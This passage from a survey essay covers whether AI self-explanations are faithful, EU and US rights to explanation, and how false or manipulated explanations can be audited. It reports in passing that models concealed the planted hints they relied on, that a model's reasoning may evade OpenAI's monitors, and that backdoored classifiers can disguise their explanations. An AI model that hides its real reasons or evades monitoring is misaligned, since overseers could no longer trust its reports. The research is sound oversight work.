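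An outsider could do much better by trial and error, as with the loan application. Someone who holds education fixed needs at most seven queries to find the age at which a model's income answer changes, provided it changes only once. The models had no way to run such queries on themselves.

### Larger models and successful edits

Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success at these tasks. But *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) found a strong relationship between success and model size. The study tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model classified a film review as positive or negative, or judged whether a statement followed from a passage. It then edited the text as little as possible to change its answer, and classified the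 edited text.

These are the shares of edits that changed the answer, averaged over three ways of prompting:

| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Does the statement follow? | Llama 3 | 20% | 88% |
| Does the statement follow? | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues call this result descriptive because they did not isolate size as the cause.

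The tasks differ in what a model needs to know. In an example from the paper, a model makes a review positive by changing "dull, predictable" to "engaging, enjoyable". Any competent reader could make that edit, because people and models largely agree on what praise looks like. Success at the house-pricing task is better evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider can't guess whether a particular model will price a house above $1.5 million at 6,000 square feet or at 6,500.

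The studies also measured success differently. Kalyvas and colleagues counted changed answers and measured how much of the original text survived, but did not look for the smallest edit that would have worked. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes one word and leaves most of the review intact, even if "slow" would have been enough. In Mayne and colleagues' terms, that edit might be valid but have a large excess distance, and their models rarely had trouble producing such edits.

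Much of the rise in the newer study came from models smaller than any that Mayne and colleagues tested, the smallest of which had 27 billion parameters. With the plainest prompt, Llama's success on film reviews rose from 3 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 80 per cent at 8 billion, but only to 82 per cent at 70 billion. Testing all ten Llama and Qwen models on Mayne and colleagues' three tables would show how much of the disagreement is due to the tasks.

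Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to list the words responsible for its answer before editing them. This usually made the edits smaller and closer to the passages that human annotators had marked as important. But compared with the plain prompt, it raised the success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in the other nine. So an explanation can look more reasonable to people without being more faithful to the model.

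### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Most self-explanations don't propose an edit. A model asked why it answered "high" is more likely to write a paragraph about age and blood pressure. One test of the paragraph is whether it helps a reader predict the model's answers about similar patients.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tried this with 28 volunteers. They took GPT-4's answers to 50 yes-or-no general-knowledge questions and wrote seven variations of each. The volunteers saw the original question and GPT-4's answer, predicted its answer to a variation, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then made predictions with GPT-4's explanation also shown.

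Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. With about 700 predictions in each condition, the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be chance. The rise in confidence is much larger, so the explanations may have made people more certain without making them noticeably more accurate.

The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and misled when it contained a persuasive detail that GPT-4's next answer did not depend on. For example, one participant read that mail carriers have a safer job than some others, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

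Language models acting as predictors appeared to benefit far more, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Part of that gain may have come from the models attempting more predictions, because they first had to decide whether they could infer an answer. On one set of questions, the weaker model scored 40.5 per cent without explanations, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

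Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found clearer benefits in a larger test. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, most of them from datasets on subjects such as health, income and employment. Five other language models predicted each model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removed:

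(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Larger models scored higher within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size. This fits the idea that size matters mainly among small models.

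Sometimes all five predictors were wrong even when they had the model's explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Given the explanation, all five predictors were wrong together in about 15 per cent of cases for the smallest Qwen model, and in 6 to 8 per cent for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

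Explanations may work better with these tables than with Hong and Roth's questions, because the same few features recur in every case. A remark that age was decisive for one patient applies directly to the next. All the predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show how much a doctor would have gained.

### Reasoning text as an explanation

A reader can also treat a model's reasoning text as an explanation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts early studies that tested such text with planted cues. In 2023, researchers gave models example questions whose correct answer was always the first option. The models followed the pattern but gave other reasons for their choices. Later models used hints hidden in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning texts.

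Such tests depend on the model being swayed by the planted cue, which happens less often with recent models. Mayne and colleagues (2026) quote Anthropic as acknowledging that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method needs no planted cue, and it gave similar results when they used reasoning text instead of the explanations written for users.

Researchers can also look for causes of behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator search a model's responses for something unexpected, edit the prompt and count how often the behaviour recurred. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed what a short program did in 26 of 30 responses. The program's inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce. After the investigator renamed them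 "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. The researchers also applied the method to reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the visible reasoning, and some cases where that reasoning was unfaithful.

Visible reasoning may become weaker evidence as models improve. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI found the model's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI also says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though mostly in tests where they were told to try.

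### When a model could know more than an observer

A model may have better evidence than the doctor simply because its input included a system prompt or reasoning text that she can't see. Another model with the same text would have the same advantage. It is disputed whether models also have privileged access, meaning that their reports draw on internal states that an observer could not infer from their inputs and outputs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates privileged access with hunger, since people know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour.

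Apparent self-knowledge can have an ordinary explanation. One model seemed able to report its own temperature setting after writing a sentence, but it was judging the style of the text, as any reader could. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

Models' general descriptions of their own conduct also contain little that is specific to them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. They then put the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". These are the average correlations between predicted and actual rates, where 1 would be perfect:

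| What the model received | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were no better at describing themselves than smaller models were. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general was that models' estimates for harmful behaviours were 15 percentage points lower. These questions concerned broad tendencies, so a model could fail them and still explain a particular answer well.

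A fairer test of privileged access gives the model and an outsider the same evidence. Researchers can train one model to predict its own behaviour, train a second on the same records of the first, and see which predicts the first better. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which the first model did better. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether an edit would change an answer. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

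The 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues supports privileged access. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations removed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the predictors' errors than the replacements did. For a predictor that starts at 70 per cent accuracy, that is roughly one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

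Similarity could account for a small advantage of a model's own explanations over another model's. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses an argument that models predict other models better the more alike they are, and every model is most like itself. An explanation from a model in another family is a poor control for similarity, because the two models differ in many ways.

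Near-identical copies would make a better control. Researchers could train two copies of a model to weigh blood pressure and cholesterol differently, then choose patients for whom both give the same answers. Each copy would explain those answers, and predictors would use each copy's explanations to predict both copies' answers for new patients. If each copy's explanations predicted its own answers better than the other copy's explanations did, neither the answers they shared nor their general similarity could explain the difference.

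Singh and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to this, in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models then reported those weights accurately. The controls made it unlikely that the models had inferred the weights from their inputs, but the reports may have come from knowledge stored during training rather than from observing the decision. Singh and colleagues would not count that as introspection in the strong sense, which they say requires a model to represent its own internal states.

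Stored knowledge would serve the doctor just as well as introspection in that sense if it matched how the model now answers, but it can go out of date. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the training improved some of their predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before the training.

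## Explanations given by the organisation that runs the system

The doctor can resubmit her patient's details, but someone refused by a bank, employer or platform usually has only one decision and one explanation, and can't run the system again. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. It claimed that any further information was a trade secret.

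CK could tell something was wrong, because a very good score doesn't explain a refusal. A false reason that fitted the decision would have been much harder to catch.

### The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The main purpose of this right is to let them contest the decision.

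The judges held that a company can't comply just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. They suggested that the Austrian court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. The remark allows a national court to accept such an explanation but does not oblige companies to provide one.

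A single counterfactual may also fail to meet another requirement in the judgment, that people can understand which of their data the system used. If a bank tells an applicant that he would have got the loan with £15,000 more income, he still doesn't know whether the system used his address.

The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation was true, since companies could otherwise give false ones. Its expert had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. The EU judges did not adopt this list as a general requirement, but they ruled that if the Austrian court confirmed that the actual assessment differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK, the company had to explain why.

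### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. *Article 86* (European Commission) lets people ask the organisation using certain "high-risk" systems for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must affect them significantly, in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (Euronews, 2025) gives analysing CVs and assessing loan applications as examples of high-risk uses. A bank could therefore owe an explanation when an employee refuses a loan on the basis of such a system's output.

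Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European Consumer Organisation, argues that "meaningful" should have the same sense in Article 86 as in CK's case. BEUC also wants guidelines that would let people obtain an explanation and then complain to a regulator if it suggests a breach. The text of Article 86 does not spell out either proposal.

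It is not entirely clear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The article falls under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026, which the EU kept when it amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, does not mention Article 86, but it postponed the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the same dates. A bank could argue that no one can use Article 86 until the classification rules apply, while an applicant could reply that the EU postponed those rules and not the right.

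The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Until these points are settled, the data protection regulation is the firmer basis for a request about a fully automated decision.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Svea Ekonomi's reply to the Finnish applicant, which pointed to a statistical score, would not have met this requirement.

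The official commentary on Regulation B lets lenders choose reasons by comparing an applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The choice can change the answer. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for savings:

| Compared with | Average for income | Average for savings | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who only just passed | 25 | 24 | Income, by 15 |
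| All applicants | 22 | 40 | Savings, by 20 |

Each answer is correct for the comparison it is based on, but the lender need not tell the applicant in the letter which comparison it used. The commentary also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short.

A reason, a counterfactual and the algorithm therefore give an applicant different information. For the invented lender that adds up income, savings and debt, they would be:

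| Type of answer | Example | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Your income was too low." | US lenders must give specific reasons |
| Counterfactual | "With £15,000 more income, we would have approved you." | EU judges suggested that a court could accept this |
| Algorithm | "Twice your income, plus savings, minus debt, must reach 100." | The EU right doesn't require full disclosure, and a complex formula alone would not satisfy it |

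None of these answers proves that the lender is telling the truth.

### The bouncer problem

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason. They divide a system's inputs into those the organisation is willing to mention and those it wants to hide, then show how it can conceal the second group:

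1. The real program decides, using all the inputs.
2. The organisation invents a second program that ignores the hidden inputs but gives the same answer for this person.
3. It explains the second program's answer instead of the first's.

The person can check whether the explanation fits both her data and the decision. The explanation CK received did not fit the decision, but one made in this way passes both checks.

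An applicant can't tell from a single explanation that the organisation is lying about which inputs it used, because an honest program, one that ignores the hidden inputs, could have made the same decision for the same reason. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such programs are easy to find. They pair each possible honest program with one that makes the opposite decision for every applicant. For any one applicant, exactly one program in each pair makes the decision the organisation needs to explain, so half of all possible honest programs would do, although not all of them would give a convincing explanation.

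Comparing the answers given to several people can expose a false explanation, because the organisation has to invent a new program for each person. Suppose a club refuses people in disguise only if they are 60 or over, but tells a 62-year-old that it refused them because of the disguise. If a 49-year-old in the same disguise gets in, the disguise can't have been the whole reason.

Le Merrer and Trédan call two people an incoherent pair if they match on every input the organisation admits to using but get different decisions. They prove that a program has such a pair if and only if it relies on hidden inputs, assuming it always gives the same decision for the same inputs.

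If a bank tells one applicant that her income was too low and approves another with the same income, the stated reason may still be true, because the second may have had more savings. To test the reason, the two applicants must match on everything the bank says it uses, and the bank may not have disclosed the full list. Le Merrer and Trédan cite a report of up to 893 features in Facebook's advertising system.

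### How many pairs it takes

To measure how hard incoherent pairs are to find, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks to predict credit risk from German bank records. They treated employment, sex and marital status, age, and whether the customer was a foreigner as the hidden inputs. For each of 50 customers, they replaced these entries with those of each of the other 49 and counted how often the decision changed.

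The table shows how many random pairs would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that changes the decision:

| Entries replaced | Decisions that changed | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

Le Merrer and Trédan give higher numbers, such as 160 pairs for all four entries, but these are for a 99.9 per cent chance. Even 107 pairs is far too many for one applicant, and a service could block anyone who sent that many queries. Finding no incoherent pair would not prove the bank was honest.

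But these networks made little use of the hidden entries, and heavier discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a lender approves 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of otherwise identical women, and would still approve each of those women if she were a man. Its decisions would then differ in 30 per cent of matched pairs, and testing 13 pairs would give a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one difference. The bouncer problem is therefore most serious for effects that are small or occur only in unusual cases.

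### Counterfactuals that are valid but misleading

An organisation can also mislead people without saying anything false. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained networks whose counterfactual explanations appeared to require equally large changes from two groups, although much smaller changes would have been enough to change the decision for one of them.

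The trick works because search methods such as Wachter's stop when no small step improves the candidate, so the answer depends on the starting point and may not be the nearest one. Slack and colleagues trained each network together with a small adjustment to the input. Searches from the original data led to distant answers for both groups, but searches from the adjusted data led to much closer ones for the favoured group. In their lender example, adding half a year to a man's age before the search led it to a much easier way for him to get the loan.

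They tested this on loan data and on a dataset about violent crime in US communities. In the crime data, the protected group was communities with a black majority, and a counterfactual described what would have to differ for the network to predict a low risk of crime. These are the average distances to the counterfactuals:

| Search method | Protected group | Other communities | Other communities, after the adjustment |
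|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's method | 35.7 | 35.3 | 1.8 |
| Wachter's method, changing fewer features | 54.2 | 52.1 | 22.6 |
| Prototypes | 22.4 | 22.7 | 8.5 |
| DiCE | 49.6 | 42.6 | 9.6 |

With Wachter's method, an auditor would see almost no difference between the groups, but the adjustment made the required change 20 times smaller for one of them. The manipulated network was 80.9 per cent accurate, compared with 81.2 per cent for an ordinary one, so its accuracy would not reveal the manipulation to an auditor.

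Resubmitting a proposed change would not expose the manipulation if that change did reverse the decision, so the auditor has to look for a smaller change that also reverses the decision. Starting the search from randomly altered data reduced the hidden advantage for Wachter's method from 20 times to 1.2 times. The manipulated network in that test was also less accurate, at 75 per cent. Slack and colleagues also recommend searching over fewer features or requiring a simpler model, but their smaller networks were less accurate too.

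The attack assumes that the organisation knows which search method the auditor will use, so an auditor could guard against it by keeping the method secret or using several. Neither step would stop an organisation from cherry-picking a convenient answer from several valid ones, which Hinns and colleagues found hard to detect.

### Later work on auditing explanations

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, examine whether users can catch false explanations by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive. They treat an explanation as a simple rule that should hold for people similar to the person who received it. The explanation is inaccurate if the system's decisions about those people often don't follow the rule, so checking it requires the decisions for several people the rule covers.

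When a system uses many inputs, an explanation may cover no one except the customer who received it. Suppose one customer in ten counts as similar to that customer on each input, independently of the others. A rule based on three inputs then covers one customer in a thousand, but a rule based on ten covers one in ten billion. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that users can't audit such explanations by pooling their results, and that a third party needs more access to the model.

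That access need not include the weights. Their result applies to auditors who don't choose which cases they see, whereas someone who can query the system can invent applicants who are all covered by the rule. They acknowledge that even a rule that predicts the decisions correctly may be misleading in some other way.

Auditors with a limited budget also have to choose which factors to check. If they check only the factors an organisation reports, it can keep a factor from being checked by leaving it out. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) proposes reserving a small share of checks for factors chosen regardless of the report, which removes the incentive to hide one without adding checks. Experiments with five language models on four benchmarks were consistent with this, but the models responded reliably only when the researchers explained explicitly how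 the audits worked. A company's lawyers would probably work out the incentives themselves, so the case for such checks may be stronger for companies than for the models tested.

Auditors can also use text explanations to spot problems. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) tests language-model classifiers that attackers have trained to give a chosen label when a hidden trigger appears. Often the attack changed the label but the explanation didn't fit the input, so an auditor could notice the mismatch with one query. Attackers who also disguised the explanation were harder to catch. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates", because checking them can show that a stated reason doesn't fit the input, but can't establish that a plausible reason caused the decision.

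### Who can check what

| Who checks | What they can do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant | Check the reason against her own data and the decision | A false reason can pass both checks |
| A group of applicants | Look for matching people with different decisions | Close matches are rare |
| An auditor with query access | Change one entry at a time and test stated counterfactuals | The program may not be the one that made the decisions |
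| A regulator or court | Demand records, old versions of the program and other people's results | It needs legal powers, time and expertise |

A single applicant can't safely experiment with her own application, because giving a bank a false income may be fraud. Groups have more options. Le Merrer and Trédan describe associations that test a nightclub by sending people who differ only in the feature under suspicion. They also suggest that users pool their results, as researchers did when they ran 43 Uber accounts to study the company's pricing.

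If the organisation changes its program, honest answers can look contradictory. For example, a bank might refuse one applicant in March, update its program in April and approve an identical applicant in May. The pair looks incoherent, but each decision may have followed the rules in force at the time. A group therefore needs the date of each decision and, if possible, the version of the program. To avoid this problem, the expert in CK's case asked only for scores produced by the same calculation rule.

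Comparisons are hard to arrange because the best evidence against a stated reason is often another person's result, which is that person's private data. In CK's case, the EU judges ruled that a company can't simply withhold such data or trade secrets, but must give them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. They rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A regulator can therefore compare thousands of applicants without showing CK their files.

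The 2026 amendments to the AI Act also strengthened some regulators' powers. The European Commission's AI Office can order companies it supervises to keep data, give it access to their systems and explain those systems. It supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms, for example, but its powers don't extend to every bank or employer.

Most of these checks need only query access, although proving that no smaller change would have worked usually requires access to the decision rule. To find out whether a lender adjusts some applicants' data before searching for counterfactuals, an investigator could inspect the software that writes the explanations, or compare the letters sent to applicants with counterfactuals she calculates herself.

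An investigator can't tell from queries alone whether the program offered for testing is the one that refused CK. An organisation could give auditors a fair program and use another for its customers. The investigator can run the archived program on past applications and compare the results with the recorded decisions, but she has to trust the records or obtain them independently. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest adapting cryptographic methods from cloud computing, in which a remote server returns a proof that it carried out the requested calculation. Such a proof could tie a decision to a particular program.

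## Do these answers explain without the mechanism?

Suppose an auditor has the program that refused a man a loan. She changes only the income on his application and finds that the program would have approved it if he had earned £15,000 more. A critic could accept this result and still object that she hasn't explained the refusal, because she can't say how the program turned his application into a decision. Philosophers of science were arguing about such objections long before anyone raised them about AI.

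### Causes and interventions

The auditor can reply using James Woodward's book *Making Things Happen* (2003), which defines a cause by what happens when someone intervenes on it. *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding* (Baron, 2023) states the definition roughly as follows: relative to a chosen set of variables, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probabilities while all the other variables in the set stay fixed.

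The lender requires twice income plus savings minus debt to reach 100, in thousands of pounds. The refused man scores 70. Raising only his income, from 40 to 55, reverses the decision, so his income was a cause of the refusal. The auditor can establish this without seeing the formula.

The definition includes changes in probability, so it also covers systems whose output varies from run to run. If removing "again" from the tenant's email halves the share of curt replies, the word is a cause of the chatbot's curtness, even though some replies are still curt. But an intervention must affect the outcome only through the factor in question. Typing a new income into a form meets that condition, but masking a word with underscores may not, because the underscores themselves could affect the output.

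Some true "if" statements don't describe causes. Baron points out that nobody can write "party" without writing an "a", yet writing the letter doesn't cause them to write the word. Similarly, if a chatbot had not written "I can't help with that", it would not have refused, but those words are the refusal itself rather than its cause.

The causes here are causes of the program's output, which may differ from causes in the world. *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI* (Buijsman, 2022) illustrates this with a flagpole. The length of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, not the other way round. But if a program calculates the pole's length from the shadow and the angle of the sun, the shadow explains the program's answer.

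### A rule that covers further cases

Buijsman doesn't think a counterfactual is enough for an explanation. Woodward's separate definition of explanation adds a generalisation linking changes in the cause to changes in the effect. The generalisation has to be at least roughly true and give the right outcome for the actual case and for at least one changed case that turns out differently.

Suppose a baseball breaks a window. Buijsman argues that "If the ball had been slower, the window would not have broken" is helpful only because it suggests that glass breaks when hit above a certain speed. "If the Earth had been heavier, the window would not have broken" can be equally true, since a strong enough pull would bring the ball down before it reached the glass, but this statement explains almost nothing unless the law of gravity is supplied too.

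In a similar case, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but labelled it correctly when the shovel was red or blue. That a red shovel would have changed the answer is baffling unless we also know some rule, such as that the classifier labels pictures that are mostly yellow "banana".

Buijsman cites a study by van der Waa and colleagues as evidence that people need rules. Participants who saw two counterfactual cases for each decision were no better than people without explanations at identifying the decisive factor or predicting the system's behaviour. Participants who saw a rule identified the factor better, but did not predict any better. One of the rules was that the system would have advised a normal dose of insulin if alcohol intake had been one unit or less. This rule is a counterfactual with a threshold, and it covers a single decision.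 The study therefore supports stating the threshold instead of giving examples, but it is weak evidence for broad rules.

A rule can cover every case and still explain very little, as a list of every possible input and output for one program would. Buijsman prefers rules in more abstract terms, and gives the example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things. When it pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was red" is a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", since it also covers other shades of red. "Because the card was stimulating" would be more abstract still if "stimulating" also covered food and tickles, but it would be a worse explanation, because those have nothing to do with this peck.

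A rule is also better if it applies to several systems. One classifier recognised a fish called a tench by the fingers in the picture. People were usually holding the tench in the training photos, so relying on fingers was the easiest way to be accurate. The same kind of explanation covers a recruitment program that learned to reject women.

Outside tests can meet much of this demand. The questions about killing weeds and killing a frozen Python script, for example, help build a rule for when an assistant objects to the word "kill". Tests would also show that the tench classifier relies on fingers, but an investigator would need the training data to confirm how it learned to.

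### What the nearest counterfactual leaves out

Baron asks a more modest question than Buijsman, whether counterfactual explanations identify real causes, and concludes that valid ones always do. If an explanation changes one entry and the decision changes, that entry meets Woodward's definition of a cause. If it changes several entries, an investigator can treat them as a single variable with many possible values. Changing that variable reverses the decision, so the group is a cause and each entry is part of a cause.

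Baron's definition of "part of a cause" is too loose. It counts a feature that is not a cause alone but belongs to a group that is. Changing income and phone number together can reverse the loan decision, so the phone number would count even if the program did not use it. The definition needs Halpern and Pearl's condition that a cause contain nothing unnecessary. The nearest counterfactual already meets that condition, because undoing an unnecessary change would produce a counterfactual closer to the original application.

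But the nearest counterfactual may leave out other causes. Suppose the program also adds 30 points for white applicants, the refused man is black, and the lender's search treats a change of race as a distance of 5:

| Change | New score | Decision | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income raised by 15 | 100 | Approved | 1.5 |
| Race changed to white | 100 | Approved | 5 |

Each change reverses the decision by itself, so income and race were both causes of the refusal. A search for the nearest valid input, such as Wachter's, reports only income. That explanation is true, but it omits that the man would have got the loan if he had been white, which he would need to know to contest the decision.

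Baron notes that a lender could choose its distance measure so that race never appears in an explanation. This can also happen with good intentions, because some methods try to give useful advice by proposing only changes that people can make. Nobody can change their race, so these methods will never reveal racial discrimination.

Race can also matter only in combination with something else. If white applicants got 20 extra points instead of 30, changing the man's race would raise his score to 90 and the program would still refuse him, but changing his race and raising his income by 5 would get him the loan.

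Baron proposes giving people two lists. The first would contain every cause, alone or in a group, with a guarantee that none is missing. People could search this list through a database instead of reading all of it. The second would contain counterfactuals chosen because they make good advice.

It is an open question whether anyone could compute the list of causes. A form with six entries has 63 possible groups of entries to test, a form with 20 has more than a million, and each entry may take many values. The list could also be too long to be useful. Woodward's definition allows any possible value, and large enough savings would have got almost anyone this loan, so savings would be listed as a cause of almost every refusal.

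An auditor who only wants to know about race doesn't need the whole list. They can look for what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, here two applications that differ only in race but get different decisions. Race can be part of a cause that contains nothing unnecessary only if such a pair exists.

### Whether one counterfactual is enough

White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, imagine Mr Jones, a 45-year-old graduate whose bank refused him a loan. His income was $32,000, and he would have got the loan with $35,000. He still doesn't know whether $35,000 was a fixed cutoff, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. He also doesn't know how much each cause mattered. They ask readers to imagine physicists who listed individual counterfactuals without looking for the equations behind them.

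The CLEAR method supplies an equation as well as counterfactuals. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs them through the system and fits an equation to the outputs. It also finds real counterfactuals by querying the system, and reports the equation's error on them. In one example, a neural network gave someone a 26 per cent chance of earning more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to married raised this to 57 per cent. The equation predicted 61 per cent, an error of four percentage points.

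CLEAR works from the system's inputs and outputs. The objection therefore counts against stopping at one counterfactual, and it leaves explanation from outside untouched.

Jones could also reply that he asked only why the bank refused him rather than approving him, and his income is a true answer to that. White and d'Avila Garcez accept that a counterfactual identifies some of the causes, but call such explanations shallow. They seem to disagree with Baron largely because they apply Woodward's definition of an explanation, whereas Baron applies Woodward's less demanding definition of a cause. They also admit that an accurate equation may be too complicated for a bank customer, who may only want to know which features mattered most.

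### The mechanist demand

For a mechanist, an equation that predicts the refusal still leaves out how the program produced it. Rabiza, in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, summarises the mechanistic approach with a phrase from two of its proponents, "explaining why by explaining how". An investigator divides a system into parts, works out what each part does and shows how the parts together produce the behaviour.

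The philosopher Carl Craver developed his account of mechanistic explanation for neuroscience. According to Rabiza, Craver requires a full explanation to describe every causally relevant part and operation. Most accounts of neural networks would fail this standard because they describe mathematical operations and leave out the hardware. Piccinini and Craver call explanations that omit some of the structure "mechanism sketches", and Rabiza thinks a sketch is often enough for AI.

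If we accept sketches, the dispute becomes about how much detail is enough. Craver's view of relevance also limits the detail required. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao 2021) summarises this view as saying that the relevant causes are those that make a difference to the contrast someone asks about. An explanation of what a program does, for example, need not follow the electrons in the processor.

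In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue for mechanistic explanations on practical grounds. They grant that some existing methods suffice to explain particular instances of a system's behaviour, and that counterfactuals help people learn what would have changed a decision. But they object that these methods don't show how the system works as a whole, and so give little guidance about how it will handle unfamiliar inputs.

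Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Researchers found that sticking a label reading "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify it as a phone. According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. Researchers also found neurons inside the model that respond both to images and to writing, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

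An explanation from inputs and behaviour is enough for a single photograph. CLIP answered "phone" rather than "apple" because of the label, and anyone could check this by peeling the label off. Kästner and Crook also want to know why CLIP relied on the label rather than the fruit. This is a different question, and examining CLIP's neurons helps to answer it.

Mechanists also use behaviour as evidence. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers studied a group of neurons that detects curves and has about 50,000 parameters across five layers. They concluded that the neurons first detect lines and then combine them into curves. To test this, they built a new network with the same design, setting its weights by hand, and it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. Kästner and Crook consider this a severe test, meaning that the proposed design would probably have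 failed it if the design were wrong. The result is strong evidence, but two networks can respond alike and still work differently.

### Two programs with the same outputs

Suppose two lenders use different programs. Program A calculates twice income plus savings minus debt. Program B does the same, but then adds 30 points if the applicant is black and takes them away again at the next step. For the refused man, the scores are:

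| Step | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Twice income plus savings minus debt | 70 | 70 |
| Add 30 if the applicant is black | No such step | 100 |
| Subtract 30 if the applicant is black | No such step | 70 |
| Decision | Refused | Refused |

The programs give the same answer for every possible application. If the variables are the entries on the form and the decision, both refusals have the same causes under Woodward's definition, and race is not one of them.

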